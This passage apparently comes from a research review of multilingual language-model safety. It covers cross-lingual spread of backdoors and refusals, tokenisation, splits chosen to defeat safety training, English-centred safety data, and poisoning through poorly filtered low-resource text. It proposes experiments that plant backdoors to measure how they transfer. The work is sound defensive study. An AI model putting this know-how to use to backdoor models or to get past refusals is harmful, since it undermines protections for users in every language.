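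Other training methods transfer less reliably. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) finds that English-only training did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Training transferred better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible reason. Harmful prompts in lower-resourced languages were only weakly connected to the representation of harm that models had learned in English. Adapting the prompts to the local culture instead of translating them literally did not change this. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

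Shared representations therefore help either the attacker or the developer, depending on whether the attack or the defence spreads further across languages, so they don't make multilingual models weaker in general. If all the training data is clean and the test is in English, they give no obvious reason to expect a multilingual model to do worse than an English-only one.

To isolate the effect of shared representations, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same English and Czech sentences, placing each sentence next to its translation for the first copy and ordering them randomly for the second. If the first copy represented the two languages more similarly, the researchers could plant a backdoor in English in both copies, separately train both to refuse in English, and measure how far the backdoor and the refusals each spread to Czech. Both should spread further in the first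 copy. Limited capacity or tokenisation couldn't explain that result, because the copies would have the same size, text and vocabulary.

### Tokenisation

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A multilingual vocabulary covers many languages and often has fewer whole words for the smaller ones. Words in those languages then break into more pieces, and a small typing error can change every piece of a word.

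*TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"), which becomes "güns ayısı" if the space moves one letter to the right. mBERT's tokeniser then produces "gün", "s", "ay" and "ısı", while Llama 3.2's produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". A Turkish reader would easily spot the misplaced space, but both models receive a sequence that includes "ay", a separate word meaning "month" or "moon".

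In the same study, similar noise lowered average performance by 0.21 in languages other than English and by 0.15 in English. A tokeniser that splits text into bytes, the units in which computers store characters, was less affected. A misplaced space changes a byte sequence only where the error occurs.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) isolated the effect of splitting by randomly choosing other valid ways to divide the same text into tokens. It tested three models in 27 languages. The table shows the average drop in performance relative to the normal split.

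| Model | Random pieces | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Models were more sensitive to random splitting in languages whose words normally break into more pieces. That could partly reflect how much text the models had seen in each language, but Ghosh and Jyothi found a similar pattern within English. On a set of school science questions, the model was more likely to answer wrongly after random splitting when a question had more pieces per word, even after the researchers accounted for whether it had answered correctly before. This is some of the best evidence that splitting itself matters.

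The study may understate the problem in the worst-affected languages because its main comparison leaves out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Qwen's tokeniser already splits text in these languages almost character by character, which left little room to vary the tokenisation.

Random splitting is not an attack, however. Geh and colleagues, whom Ghosh and Jyothi cite, got past safety training with deliberately chosen splits, but they tested only English. Nobody appears to have shown that such attacks succeed more often in languages whose words are split into more pieces.

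When multilingual and monolingual models are compared in the same language, tokenisation should matter most outside English. A Turkish-only model can fill its vocabulary with Turkish words, while a multilingual model has to split its vocabulary among languages. English usually gets a large share, so an English-only model has less of an advantage over a multilingual one. Still, Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on a single language, including English, learned less efficiently with a multilingual vocabulary.

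The attack results in 45 languages don't fit this explanation well. Each Goldfish model had a vocabulary built for its own language, yet XLM-R base, with one vocabulary for about 100 languages, was harder to attack. The models differ in other ways, so tokenisation may still have made XLM-R more vulnerable without outweighing its advantages.

Researchers could test the effect of tokenisation by training two multilingual models that differ only in their tokenisers. One would use an ordinary shared vocabulary, and the other would use a vocabulary designed to split every language into about the same number of pieces per word. If tokenisation causes the gap between languages, the gap should be smaller in the second model. Fine-tuning on English alone may also reduce the problem, even though it is worse in other languages. When Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned models on English text split in many different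 ways, the models became more robust in other languages too.

### Defences built for English

*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) describes most earlier work on safety training as heavily centred on English. Dan and colleagues add that the human preference data developers use to teach models which answers people want comes mainly from a few high-resource languages. A chatbot may therefore answer a dangerous request in Zulu because nobody trained it to refuse in Zulu. The gap would then come from a lack of investment, and a developer could close it without removing languages from the model.

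If English-centred safety training explains the gap between languages, the gap should be small before safety training, grow during it, and be absent in systems that never had it. But some lower-resourced languages were also easier to attack in Lent's topic classifiers, which involved no refusals, so this explanation can't account for every difference between languages.

Two findings on chatbots also count against the explanation that safety training in English is the main influence. Shen and colleagues found that safety training in lower-resourced languages barely helped. In the large test by Zhang and colleagues, every configuration of Grok and DeepSeek was weakest in English on the main set of requests. English should have been their safest language if this explanation were right.

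Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, but developers also choose how much to invest in pretraining text for each language. According to Longpre and colleagues, only 8% of Llama 3's training tokens were not English. Safety training in Zulu may have little effect on a model that was trained on too little Zulu text to interpret the requests. In that case, the developer could still fix the problem by investing in Zulu, but would have to start with ordinary text instead of examples of refusals.

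Model size may matter as well as the amount of safety data. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports that forcing the eight-billion-parameter Llama to answer in the user's language could make it less safe. The 70-billion-parameter version combined safety with answers in the right language best when it was trained on high-resource data. A developer with a small model may therefore get less protection from the same training data.

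This explanation gives no reason to prefer a monolingual model. A Zulu-only chatbot would also need safety training in Zulu, and without it would not have learned to refuse harmful requests. A multilingual chatbot could carry over some of its English safety training. The Zulu-only chatbot would be less vulnerable only if its developer had invested more in Zulu safety training.

The noise that failed to protect the multilingual embeddings is a separate problem, because it failed even on English text.

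A direct test would train one pretrained model on equal amounts of safety data in English and Zulu, written by native speakers rather than translated. Researchers would measure the gap in vulnerability between the two languages before and after this training. If the gap closed, missing safety data was probably the cause. If it remained, they could add ordinary Zulu text to the pretraining data and repeat the safety training. If that closed the gap, the first round had probably failed because the model was too weak in Zulu.

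### Model size and training data

The multilingual models in several studies were larger than the monolingual ones or were trained on more text. A difference in attack success may therefore have little to do with the number of languages, and either type of model can appear more vulnerable.

The effect of model size depends on the attack. Larger models tend to memorise more, and He and colleagues concluded that backdoors also spread more readily between languages in more powerful models. Howe and colleagues found that larger models were safer against altered inputs on some tasks but not others.

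Safety training changes this. Among the safety-trained Qwen2.5 chat models in the same study, larger ones were consistently harder to attack. Larger classifiers trained on examples of attacks also needed fewer examples to improve, though they used more computation. A large multilingual model with good safety training could therefore be more secure than a small monolingual one, even if the extra languages did some harm.

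Training data also helps to explain why word-substitution attacks succeeded more often against mBERT than against XLM-R base. Both models cover about 100 languages, so the number of languages can't explain the gap, and they have the same number and width of layers. Conneau and colleagues trained XLM-R on far more text, with about a hundred times as much on average for lower-resourced languages. XLM-R also has a vocabulary about twice as large, so tokenisation may have contributed.

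The quality of the training text matters as well as the quantity. When Foroutan and colleagues gave smaller languages a larger share of the training data, English loss rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400, but it held steady when the languages kept their natural shares. The researchers attribute the rise to noisy text in the smallest languages. Adding the same languages can therefore do some harm to a model's English or none, depending on how much of each the developer uses, though the researchers did not test attacks on these models.

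Multilingual models could also be easier to poison because some of their training data is noisy and less carefully checked. He et al. argue that the usual filters work mainly for high-resource languages, so malicious text in other languages is more likely to get through. Their experiments did not compare how often filters catch tampered text in different languages. If they are right, the poisoned text could also affect English users through shared representations.

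To measure how much of the gap size and amount of training data can explain, researchers could train two English-only models that differ in both by as much as the monolingual and multilingual models being compared. If their vulnerability differs by a similar amount, size and data could explain the original gap without the extra languages. To test the effect of data quality, researchers could train two multilingual models on the same languages and amounts of text, but filter the text in lower-resourced languages more carefully for one of them. If that model were harder to attack, developers could reduce vulnerability by improving the data, without dropping any languages.
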